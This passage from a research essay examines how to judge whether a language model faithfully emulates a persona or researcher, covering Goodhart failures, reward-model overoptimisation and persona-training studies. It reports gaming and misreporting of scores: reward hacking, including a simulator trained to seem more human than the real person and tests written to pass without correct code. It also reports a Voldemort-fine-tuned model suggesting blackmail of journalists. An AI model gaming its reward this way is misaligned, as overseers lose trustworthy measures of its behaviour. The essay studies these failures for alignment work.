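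A strong general reasoning model is likely to be a better judge than one that specialises in characters. In the study, two models that ByteDance had fine-tuned for role-play identified speakers less accurately than the models they came from, while models trained to reason did better than the rest.

### Near misses

A judge can easily spot a cheerful reply from a gloomy character. It is harder to spot a reply that suits the situation and sounds reasonable but belongs to someone slightly different. Li, Wei and colleagues built a test from these harder cases, using a dataset of replies written to express high or low levels of five personality traits.

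In one example, a friend congratulates the speaker on finishing a book. The target persona is highly agreeable, and the matching reply thanks the friend warmly for their kindness. One near miss is a reply written for an extravert, which is also grateful but proposes dinner and drinks. The other keeps the original reply but changes the profile to someone anxious and easily stressed. A judge passes only if it scores the true match above both near misses.

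Li, Wei and colleagues' own method, PRISM, asks about three aspects of a reply separately:

- task framing, meaning what the reply is trying to get done;
- interpersonal stance, meaning how the speaker treats the other person;
- linguistic style.

For each aspect, the judge model chooses between "fits the persona", "unclear" and "doesn't fit". PRISM scores the reply by averaging the probability that the model assigns to "fits the persona" over the three aspects, rather than using the model's written answer. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, the reply scores 0.7, and the operator can see which aspect lowered the score. The method requires access to these probabilities, so it works most easily with open models.

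| Judge | Method | Match beats both near misses | Match beats a near miss, ties count half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | One overall score | 3.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1 | Three aspects separately | 60.3% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | One overall score | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | Three aspects separately | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | One overall score, after considering the three aspects | 46.6% | 79.1% |
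| People, on a sample | One overall score | 75.0% | 90.5% |

The overall judges' low scores in the third column are almost certainly due to ties. Llama gets 3.9%, far below the 33% it would get by ranking the three at random. An overall judge can only give whole numbers from 1 to 5, so it often gives the match and a near miss the same score, and the third column counts that as a failure. PRISM's scores are averaged probabilities, which hardly ever tie.

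The last column gives a fairer comparison. Asking about the aspects separately still helps the smaller models, by 9 points for Qwen and 18 for Llama. But the lead of Qwen with PRISM over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 22 points to less than 2. A large part of PRISM's advantage over a much stronger judge therefore comes from its finer scale.

The ties are still a defect in the overall judges. Li, Wei and colleagues found that these judges gave many near misses high scores, which is a problem for an operator comparing two similar anchors. Telling the judge to think about the three aspects before giving one score did not reliably fix this. On the strict measure, GPT-5.4 rose from 44.6% to 46.6%, but Qwen fell from 36.5% to 28.4%.

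No single aspect was best on the near misses, so an operator should keep all three. Task framing comes closest to capturing a decision because it includes what the speaker is inclined to do, but it still falls far short. Answers A and B both advise a colleague on where to spend money, so they could get the same mark for task framing while recommending different experiments. An operator could add a fourth question about the recommendation, but the judge would then need to know which recommendation fits the persona.

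### Saying the name and acting the part

The judges described so far treat fidelity to a persona as one quantity, or as several to average. *Personascope* (2026), by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, measures two quantities separately. Persona-adoption depth measures whether the model claims the character's identity, denies being an AI, and keeps this up when asked to drop the act. Value drift measures how much the persona changes the model's behavior, mostly on harmful requests and moral questions. GPT-4.1 judged the replies, and both scores run from 0 to 1.

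One study used four methods to give GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. All four versions gave nearly the same answer to "Who are you?"

| How the persona was induced | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that a special tag activates | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
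| A short instruction to be Voldemort and stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The versions differed when the experimenters asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. The one with examples in the prompt refused, as the default assistant would, but the one with ordinary fine-tuning suggested finding compromising material on the journalists.

A small change to the prompt can also lower value drift much more than depth. When the prompt was only "You are Lord Voldemort.", depth was still 0.85, but value drift fell to 0.18. Most of the change in behaviour depended on also telling the model to answer in character. An operator who checked an anchor by asking the emulation who it was would have seen little difference between the two prompts.

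Value drift, as Berczi and colleagues define it, mainly tracks movement towards harm, so it is the wrong measure of a simulated researcher's behaviour. Their benign test persona, Curie, showed almost no value drift even when the model adopted it deeply. An emulated alignment researcher would probably get the same score whether or not it chose the experiments the real researcher would choose. It is therefore better to measure identity and behaviour separately, with behavioural questions suited to the person.

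The scores also depend on how those questions are worded. When the experimenters replaced leading questions with open ones, one Voldemort score fell from 0.94 to 0.55, and another configuration's score fell from 0.80 to zero. Changing the judge made much less difference. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rescored the four versions in the table, no depth score moved by more than 0.01, and the largest change in value drift was from 0.64 to 0.58. Berczi and colleagues describe the project as work in progress, and most of their configurations rest on eight samples per question.

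### Experts on Daniel Dennett

Perhaps people who know the person's work can do what these models can't. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser tested this in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who agreed to take part. They and Matthew Crosby fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on most of Dennett's writing.

Dennett wrote a paragraph-long answer to each of ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, God and free will. The experimenters put the same questions to the model and kept the first four answers to each that passed some mechanical checks, such as being about as long as Dennett's and not containing his name. They did not select answers for quality. They also standardised quotation marks and dashes so that punctuation would not give Dennett away.

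Participants saw the five answers in random order and tried to pick Dennett's, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The participants were 25 experts on his work, 302 readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's blog and 98 paid online participants. The experimenters expected the experts to get at least 80% right.

The experts answered 51% of the questions correctly. None got all ten right, and only one got nine. Blog readers did almost as well, at 48%, though many of them had graduate degrees in philosophy. The online participants got about 24%. The experts also rated how much each answer resembled something Dennett might say, on a five-point scale. His own answers averaged 3.5 and the model's averaged 2.3.

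The hardest question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett answered that today's smart machines don't have beliefs, because they aren't autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts picked his answer. Eleven picked a model-generated answer that some robots already have beliefs. It cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, as Dennett often did. In *Results* (2022), a blog post on the study, Schwitzgebel observes that the two most popular answers conflict with Dennett's real one but have a "broadly Dennettian flavor".

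The most popular choice was a case of answer A. It had the right references and a position that Dennett might have held, but it was not what he answered. The experts had good reasons for choosing it, since some of Dennett's early work suggests that he would happily credit machines with beliefs. He later told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he did regard chess computers as very limited agents. So the experts may have been partly right about his general view, even though they misidentified his answer.

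Some of the successes are also weak evidence about Dennett's views. One blog reader improved after noticing that the real Dennett used first names for people he knew. Another rejected Dennett's real answer on free will because its closing joke looked like off-topic output from a language model. Both were judging whether the text came from Dennett rather than whether he would accept its conclusion.

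In *Results*, Schwitzgebel stresses that the study was not a Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden partner at length. The participants saw one short answer at a time, and Schwitzgebel has no doubt that the experts would soon have identified the model in a real conversation. A current model would presumably be harder to identify than GPT-3, which is now very old. It might also represent Dennett's views better, but we couldn't infer that from a lower success rate among the experts.

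### Grading without the answer

The Dennett experts knew far more about him than a persona description could hold, and they still often preferred an answer that wasn't his. A judge who doesn't know what the person would choose can grade only whether such a person might plausibly choose a given answer. That is enough to rule out a blunder, such as an emulation of the researcher that wants to skip every control. It helps much less when two options are both defensible, which is when people would want to consult the emulation.

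A more capable judge won't necessarily solve this. To know that the researcher would fund the check, a judge has to predict her choice, which is also the emulation's job. A judge that did this reliably would be a better emulation than the one it was scoring, and the operator would need her real choices to confirm that it was reliable. Giving the judge her corpus helps on questions she has already written about. On a new question, the judge has to extrapolate from the same essays as the emulation. If both are built on the same model, they may well make the same wrong guess, and the judge would then give that guess a 5.

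If the operator has a record of which experiment the researcher chose, the judge only has to identify which experiment a reply recommends. It can then pass answer B and fail answer A without any information about her style.

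## Why choosing the highest score can lower fidelity

An operator with no record of the researcher's choices still has to pick an anchor setting, and the in-character score is readily available. Sounding like her is often good evidence that a recommendation is hers. Someone who found an unsigned memo in exactly her voice could reasonably conclude that she wrote it, and therefore that its recommendation was hers. That evidence weakens once someone adjusts the emulation to make it sound like her.

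### How a voice stops being evidence

In the researcher's corpus, voice and judgement go together because one mind produced both. Years of watching good results turn out to be wrong taught her to fund checks before scaling up and gave her the habit of writing "suppose I'm wrong about this". The phrase is a good sign of the decision because both come from that experience, not because the phrase causes the decision.

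An anchor that affects only voice breaks that link. Suppose the operator adds an instruction to open with the phrase and joke about benchmarks. The phrase now appears because of the instruction, whichever experiment the reply recommends. The score rises, but it is no longer evidence about decisions.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a similar case from programming. Unit tests tend to accompany correct code because careful programmers write both. A language model told to add tests can write passing tests without any of that care, so the tests no longer indicate that the code is correct.

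A reasonable objection to this argument is that language models learn from text in which voice and judgement go together, so changing a model's voice may also change its judgement. A model asked to write like the researcher might start predicting her conclusions too. The anchor would then be acting on something close to the shared cause, and fidelity would rise with the score. How often this happens has to be tested, and it probably depends on the anchor, because a prompt that explains what she believes and why should affect the model's judgement more than a list of her catchphrases does. The causal argument is therefore a reason to distrust the score, but an operator can't use it to predict how much a particular anchor will reduce fidelity.

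### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) divides the ways a proxy can fail into four kinds. A proxy is a measure that stands in for the real goal. Here the proxy is the in-character score, and the goal is an emulation that decides as the researcher would. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates the four kinds with examples about height and basketball.

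| Kind | What goes wrong | Basketball | Emulated researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high proxy also chooses for error in the proxy | A random seven-footer is probably a worse player than their height suggests | The top-scoring setting owes part of its lead to luck in the replies it produced |
| Extremal | At extreme values, the usual relation no longer holds | The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk | Strong steering produces a caricature who doubts everything, including sound results |
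| Causal | Someone changes the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the goal | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball | An instruction to use her catchphrases leaves the choice of experiment as it was |
| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends | Aspiring players lie about their height | A model trained on a judge's score learns to cite her old essays in support of any recommendation |

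Several of these failures can happen at once. For example, the catchphrase instruction is a causal failure, and if the operator makes it strong enough, it is also an extremal failure.

Manheim and Garrabrant split causal failure into three cases, all of which can arise with anchors. In one, metric manipulation, someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades. An emulation that pastes whole sentences from the corpus does much the same. In another, intermediary intervention, someone acts on a step between the goal and the measure. For example, the researcher hedges because she has doubts, and a classifier counts hedges. Instructing the emulation to hedge more then raises its score without reproducing her doubts.

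Changing something that affects both the emulation's voice and its decisions is more promising. For example, giving it the researcher's private notes on past experiments might improve both. But the score could then be less useful, because once every setting has the notes, the remaining differences in score come mostly from other things, such as how many jokes each one produces.

Garrabrant also points out that causal failure goes away if one samples and chooses rather than intervening. An operator who draws twenty replies from an unaltered emulation and keeps the most characteristic one hasn't forced the voice on any of them. This preserves whatever link the emulation has between voice and judgement, though that link may be weaker than the researcher's own. Regressional and extremal failure can still occur. Turning up a steering vector is an intervention, so it can lead to causal failure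 as well.

Extremal failure has two forms. The operator may have fitted too simple a relation to too few observations, such as "more doubt means more like her", when the researcher doubts some kinds of result and trusts others. Or the relation may change beyond some point, for instance when heavy steering damages the model's ability to reason. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. An operator can't find this change by studying moderate settings more closely.

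*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters for tuning because people often treat evidence that a score overstates fidelity as if it showed that tuning to the score lowers fidelity, which is a stronger claim.

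### A smaller gain than the score promises

Suppose an operator tries twenty anchor settings and keeps the one with the highest score. Measure both score and fidelity in standard deviations from the average setting, and assume that the two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3. (The 0.3 is invented.)

The winner's score will be high simply because it is the best of twenty. For n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the expected maximum as

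n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. At n = 20 this comes to 1.87, so the winning setting scores 1.87 standard deviations above average.

The highest-scoring setting's expected fidelity is 0.3 × 1.87 = 0.56 standard deviations above average. If one standard deviation of fidelity corresponds to 4 percentage points of decision agreement, an operator who assumes the score measures fidelity exactly expects a gain of 7.5 points but gets about 2.2 on average. The setting also has roughly a 28% chance of being less faithful than the average setting.

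| Settings tried | Expected top score | Expected gain in fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

Although the gain is disappointing, trying more settings always helps on average under these assumptions, and the operator should still choose the highest score, as Garrabrant advises. A second measure with independent errors would give an unbiased estimate of the chosen setting's fidelity, as a held-out test set does for a trained model.

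Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero among the highest scorers, yet the expected value of the goal keeps rising with the score. An operator who looked only at the top few settings would see almost no relation between score and fidelity and might wrongly conclude that selection had been pointless.

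Choosing the top score lowers fidelity only if the relation between score and fidelity reverses at high scores. A low correlation between the two isn't enough to show that this happens.

### When fidelity actually falls

In this example, which uses invented figures, an anchor has one adjustable setting, a steering strength from 0 to 3. The operator scores the emulation's voice at each strength and, unusually, can also compare its choices with a set of the researcher's real decisions.

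| Steering strength | In-character score | Decision agreement | Change in score | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.62 | | |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.66 | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.53 | +0.06 | −0.13 |

An operator who tunes by the score picks strength 3, where the emulation matches the researcher on 53 of 100 decisions. It would have matched on 62 with no steering and on 69 at strength 1.

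A plausible reason for such a pattern is that gentle steering stops the emulation from sliding back to the default assistant, which restores some of the researcher's scepticism along with her phrases. Stronger steering adds more of her phrases without recovering any more of her judgement, and by strength 3 the emulation answers every proposal with her best-known opinion.

Checking the score beforehand might not have caught this. Across strengths 0, 1 and 2, the correlation between score and agreement is 0.69, which seems to validate the score, but across strengths 1, 2 and 3 it is −0.90. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies models trained for legal reasoning, proposes tracking the rolling correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward during training. A value near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards 0 or below is a warning. The correlations here are very noisy because each window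 has only three settings. The method also requires a true measure, so an operator who has only voice scores can't use it.

The reversal can also happen without any steering. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that responds to a prompt with a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The score ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, so it looks informative in everyday use. However, the bad answer has a spurious feature that gives it the highest score.

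Drawing several answers and keeping the top scorer has a similar effect to the training in the source's example, which shifts the model towards high-scoring answers. Average quality is 0.74 with one draw and rises to 0.84 with five, because the good answer usually beats the mediocre one. With twenty draws, there is a 33% chance that the bad answer turns up at least once and wins, so average quality falls to 0.73, and with a hundred it falls to 0.47.

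For an emulated researcher, the bad answer could be a reply consisting almost entirely of her catchphrases. Such replies are rare, so they would barely affect a test of the score on ordinary replies. But an operator who generates a hundred replies and keeps the one scored as most characteristic will nearly always end up with one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show when to expect harm from selecting on a proxy. They model the proxy as the goal plus an error, and find that the result depends on the error's tail, meaning how often very large errors occur. With normal errors, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers weakens extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, rare but enormous errors dominate the top of the ranking, and the correlation there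 can become negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak Goodhart" for cases where further optimisation is useless and "strong Goodhart" for cases where it is harmful.

For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rough limit on selection. If the overall correlation is ρ, choosing a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. At ρ = 0.9, that means keeping at least about the top half. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. At ρ = 0.3, the formula gives more than 100%, so no amount of selection would be safe.

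This result is very different from the benign case, where the same correlation of 0.3 supported picking the best of a thousand. An operator can't tell from the average correlation which case applies. That depends on whether the score occasionally makes huge errors. Voice scores seem vulnerable to such errors because catchphrases are so easy to pile up.

Majka and El-Mhamdi add that the errors can depend on the goal. In one of their examples, the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, and optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. A caricature fits that description if the replies that most overstate her voice also show the least of her judgement.

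### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of a proxy that helps at first and then harms come from reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a large reward model's scores as the true goal, because human judges would have been expensive, and called these scores "gold". They trained smaller proxy models on the large model's preferences, optimised answers against each proxy, and measured how the gold score changed.

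The experimenters optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that its answers get higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score was approximately

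- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy and method. Roughly, α describes how much the proxy helps at first and β how quickly that benefit shrinks. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With best-of-n, the gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance.

For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can convert a peak into a number of samples. If α/(2β) were 2, the best choice would be to keep the top answer of about 150, and losing all of the gain would take about 24 million samples. Best-of-n is therefore a fairly gentle form of optimisation when the proxy is reasonable. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

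The curves show averages over many questions, so a few examples could mislead an operator. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among ten was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer among a hundred was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme to interpret the fall in gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold score would always rise with the proxy score, only more slowly. It fell, so regressional failure couldn't fully explain the result. They attributed most of the fall to extremal failure. For example, longer answers may be better within the proxy's training data, but optimisation can make answers so long that extra length no longer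 helps.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the approach with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how far to optimise given the amount of comparison data behind the proxy. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If K is much below log M, the operator is leaving improvement unused. If it is much above, the extra optimisation brings no more true gain and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

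Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For their smallest proxy, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while a linear fit in M explained 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the general finding that extra data has diminishing returns. In the simplest version of the theory, where every comparison is relevant to every prompt, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the limit by only about 40%.

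The theory gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't predict how steeply performance drops once the operator optimises too far. Both studies also used a model in place of people. Still, the dependence on M is a problem for anyone emulating a researcher, because one person leaves few recorded choices. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Newer models need less data, but a few dozen decisions would support very little optimisation.

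A voice score is in a worse position because it uses no comparisons of decisions, and an operator can't use either curve to find where the peak lies for such a score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an imperfect proxy can still do some good if the optimiser is weak enough, a general result called "Goldilocks' law". For a voice score, "weak enough" might mean using it only to discard settings that have plainly lost the persona.

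### The robot that imitates best by failing

In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, gives a reason to doubt that replacing crude scores with a better measure of resemblance would fix the problem. His argument concerns an AI "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that.

Christiano thinks the idea is more sensible than it looks and answers three early objections. If it is unclear what it means for a person to be "in the AI's situation", we can picture the person operating the AI by remote control. If the person is bad at the task, the copycat could imitate a person who has help from other AI systems. Predicting a person may seem a roundabout way to solve a problem, but the predictor can use ordinary problem-solving methods, such as a planning algorithm to predict someone's plan.

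The main appeal of an AI that copies its user is safety. If it never does anything its user wouldn't do, it won't try to take over the world unless the user would. The case for emulating a trusted researcher depends on the same guarantee.

A machine can be superhuman in many respects and still fall short of people in others, so it cannot copy a person exactly in any rich domain. Someone then has to decide which inexact copy is best.

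Christiano's example is a robot learning to stack blocks from a human. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. In the other 5% of trials, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failure.

We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But Christiano names three natural definitions of the "best" imitation, and by all of them, a robot that fails every time is better.

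- *The chance that robot and human do the same thing.* A robot that always fails matches the human in 5% of trials. A robot that always stacks slowly never does, because the human never takes ten seconds.
- *The KL divergence between their behaviours.* Measured from robot to human, it is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, since the human gives that outcome a probability of zero. For constant failure it is log 20, or about 3.
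- *The difficulty of telling them apart.* A judge who sees one trial, equally likely to come from either, can identify the slow stacker every time. Against the constant failure, the judge is right 97.5% of the time.

A robot that failed in 5% of trials and stacked slowly in the rest would do as well on the judge's error rate as one that always failed. The robot that always failed would do better on the other two measures. A slow success earns no credit on any of the three.

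An emulation that is less able than the researcher is in the robot's position. On a hard problem, she usually sees the decisive experiment and describes it in a few dry lines. On a bad day, she makes a joke, restates her general doubts and puts off the decision. An emulation that can't reproduce her insight may still be able to reproduce her bad days perfectly. It might also be able to reach the right experiment through two pages of plodding analysis that she would never write. The choice between these two responses is the same as the choice between answers A and B, and a measure of resemblance gives the bad-day response the higher score.

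The problem remains even with today's strong language models, because the emulation only has to be weaker than the researcher at one thing. A model that is better than her at mathematics may still be worse at judging which results will replicate.

A perfect imitator would not have this problem. A robot that could stack blocks in three seconds would get its best score by doing so 95% of the time, and an emulation that could reproduce everything the researcher writes would match her decisions as well as her jokes. Better models also seem likely to shrink the problem steadily, because a good enough predictor, given enough data, will learn whatever it can about her. But an operator comparing anchors has an imperfect emulation by assumption, and has to choose which of its imperfections to accept.

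Another reply is to choose a measure that counts a slow stack as close to a fast one. That works for blocks, where anyone can see that the tower is standing. For a researcher's written answers, someone has to decide which differences matter. For a user who wants her judgement, it matters most that the answer makes the same choice she would. Decision agreement measures this, so the plodding analysis gets a full score when it picks the experiment she would pick.

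Christiano concludes that imitation gives no real guarantee that an agent won't do things its user wouldn't do, and that we shouldn't want one, since the human never does the slow stack. The suggested fallback is to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. Christiano calls this sensible but wants to avoid some of its problems, including the one Gao and colleagues measured, since a rater's score is also a proxy. An operator who optimises for a rater's score instead of resemblance therefore still has to watch for the point where a higher score no longer means higher fidelity.

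A follow-up, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, suggests having the human perform the task in a way that the machine could also manage. The human and the machine each try to pass for the other, while a second AI system tries to tell them apart, but the human must always succeed at the task. If the human in the blocks example slowed down to ten seconds, slow stacking would become the best imitation. The scheme works only for tasks that both can do in some common way. If the task is to move, but one can only walk and the other can only crawl, the machine learns nothing.

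The researcher could slow down in a similar way by stating her choices and reasons in plain sentences, without the jokes and the old essays. A weaker model could write such sentences too, so it would no longer need to sound like her to agree with her.

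## What experiments find when persona scores rise

The theory leaves open whether optimising a particular persona score will raise or lower fidelity, so experiments are a useful guide. Three groups have trained models to score higher on consistency, role-play or human likeness. Others have tested, without further training, whether a model that seems to hold its persona also makes the choices that go with it.

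### Training for consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B. The reward was prompt-to-line consistency, which is the share of lines that fit the persona description. A larger Llama model judged each line.

The score rose by 58.5% for chat partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients compared with the untrained model, and it stayed high as conversations grew longer. Abdulhai and colleagues summarize this as a drop in inconsistency of over 55%. If the chat partners started at 0.62, the same model's score in the earlier measurements, a 58.5% rise would take them to about 0.98, a level at which the judge flags almost nothing.

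These gains are on the score that the training rewarded. People also rated ten dialogues from the trained model, and their ratings supported the improvement. But the personas were invented, so the ratings, like the score, could only measure consistency.

The judge's printed verdicts suggest what this reward encourages. It judged each line without the rest of the conversation. In one dialogue, the model plays Ethan, a sustainability coordinator at a Wisconsin brewery, but says that he grew up in the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. The judge fails that line. Two replies later, Ethan describes joining the rescue non-profit through a mentor and working there for over five years. The judge passes this line, even though it continues the invented career, because on its own it suits someone who cares about the environment. In another dialogue, the judge passes a line in which a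 character called Deborah thanks her partner for sharing a passion for nature, though almost anyone could have said it.

Both dialogues are ordinary simulated conversations rather than results of the training, so they aren't evidence of what the trained model learned. They do show that safe remarks earn the maximum reward. An emulated researcher trained this way could learn to make unobjectionable comments about rigour, and its score would rise whether or not it chose the experiments she would choose.

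### When the story improves and the character doesn't

The most direct evidence that persona training can lower fidelity comes from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*. They trained three small models to play any character from a written profile, using 30,000 examples from existing role-play datasets and a standard method called GRPO. For each example, the model wrote five replies, a judge model scored them, and training made the above-average ones more likely.

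The judge scored each reply on conversational ability, consistency with the character, handling of other people and progress in the story. It also scored some reasoning the model wrote before replying. A prompt called Psy-CoT divided that reasoning into three steps: reading the situation, working out how the character would feel about it, and deciding what the character would do.

Xu and colleagues then tested the models on CoSER, a role-play benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The table shows two of CoSER's four scores before training, after standard training, and after training with a repair called RAPO.

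| Model | Measure | Untrained | Standard training | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Storyline consistency | 48.1 | 53.3 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Character fidelity | 37.4 | 34.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Storyline consistency | 47.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Character fidelity | 35.7 | 34.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Storyline consistency | 37.4 | 53.0 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Character fidelity | 30.2 | 35.1 | 34.0 |

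Standard training made Qwen2.5-7B's stories more consistent but its characters less faithful. Three other training algorithms with the same reward had the same effect, in one case lowering fidelity to 28.7. The average of the four benchmark scores rose every time, so someone who looked only at the average would have missed the drop in fidelity.

Llama is a counterexample, since its fidelity rose by almost five points under standard training. It had started with by far the lowest scores of the three. Perhaps a model that can barely follow a scene becomes more faithful just by becoming more competent, while a better model starts with more fidelity that training can reduce.

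The reward may not explain all of the losses on the two Qwen models. The trained versions used the Psy-CoT prompt and the untrained ones didn't, and the prompt may do some harm by itself. When Xu and colleagues added it to a larger Qwen model without any training, that model's score on a second benchmark fell from 3.77 to 3.68. GPT-4o-mini scored fidelity, but a different model gave the rewards, so part of the fidelity loss could come from differences in how the two models score it.

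Xu and colleagues kept seeing stock gestures and thoughts that would suit many characters, even as rewards rose during training. Their explanation is that the reward applies to a whole reply. When a reply scores well, training encourages every token in it equally, so a generic sigh gets as much encouragement as a remark that only this character would make.

RAPO, short for role-aware policy optimisation, tries to separate the two. For each token, it measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next, first with the character's profile removed from the prompt and then with the profile included. Writing H for that uncertainty (the entropy of the model's predictions), the difference is

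s = H(without profile) − H(with profile)

If s is at least 0.1 in either direction, RAPO treats the token as specific to the role. It gives these tokens up to 20% more weight in replies that scored well. It also reduces their penalty by up to 10% in replies that scored badly, so that training doesn't discourage the model from trying things in character.

For Qwen2.5-7B, fidelity was 37.5 with RAPO and 34.5 with standard training. This comparison is cleaner because both versions used Psy-CoT and the same reward. But the untrained model had scored almost the same as RAPO, so RAPO prevented a loss without producing a gain. It did better than that on Qwen3-4B, and slightly worse than standard training on Llama. Five PhD candidates who compared replies side by side preferred RAPO to the untrained models 70% of the time and to the other training methods 55–60% of the time.

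A printed example illustrates what RAPO strengthens. Dr Selene Orrick, a scientist who studies alien rocks, enters an underground hall. The untrained model has her lead the way and tell the others to stay close, as any expedition leader might. The RAPO version is much more recognisably Selene, because it mentions her amber eyes and the scar on her nose and has her speak in clipped measurements.

However, a profile affects a character's phrases as well as her choices, and Xu and colleagues give a signature phrase as an example of a role-specific token. The method could strengthen the phrase "suppose I'm wrong about this" for the researcher with the lie detector as readily as the recommendation to fund the check.

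### Replies that pass for the real ones

The best evidence on the other side comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, they trained Qwen3-8B to write a particular real person's next message in chats with AI assistants and in Reddit discussions. After some initial training on real messages, they switched to reinforcement learning with a reward modelled on the Turing test.

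The judge saw some of the person's earlier messages and two replies to the same context, one by the person and one by the model, in random order. It rated from 1 to 7 which reply was the person's. A 1 meant that the real reply looked much more likely to be the person's, and a 7 meant that the model's did. With s as that rating, the reward was

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

so a 6 or a 7 earned no more than a 5. Wang and colleagues added the cap after preliminary experiments in which the model learned to seem "more human" to the judge than the actual human. They regarded this as reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. A perfect simulator should score about 4, because the judge would have no way to choose.

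A different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the replies of the model trained with the cap harder to tell from real ones than those of any other model tested. Wang and colleagues also recruited 360 people to pick the real reply from a pair. The participants chose the trained model's reply 50% of the time on Reddit and 57% on chat, so on chat they mistook the simulated reply for the real one more often than they identified the real one correctly. The margin of error for chat runs from 52% to 62%, so this was probably not chance, and the cap may not have prevented all the overshoot it was supposed to.

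The model trained to pass for the person also covered more of what the person said than the starting model did. A judge measured this by listing the key points of each real reply and scoring how well the model's reply covered them. Wang and colleagues had trained a rival model on this kind of similarity score, and the two models did about equally well. On a third dataset, of task-oriented dialogues that neither had trained on, similarity was 0.18 for the starting model, 0.31 for the rival and 0.32 for the model trained with the Turing reward.

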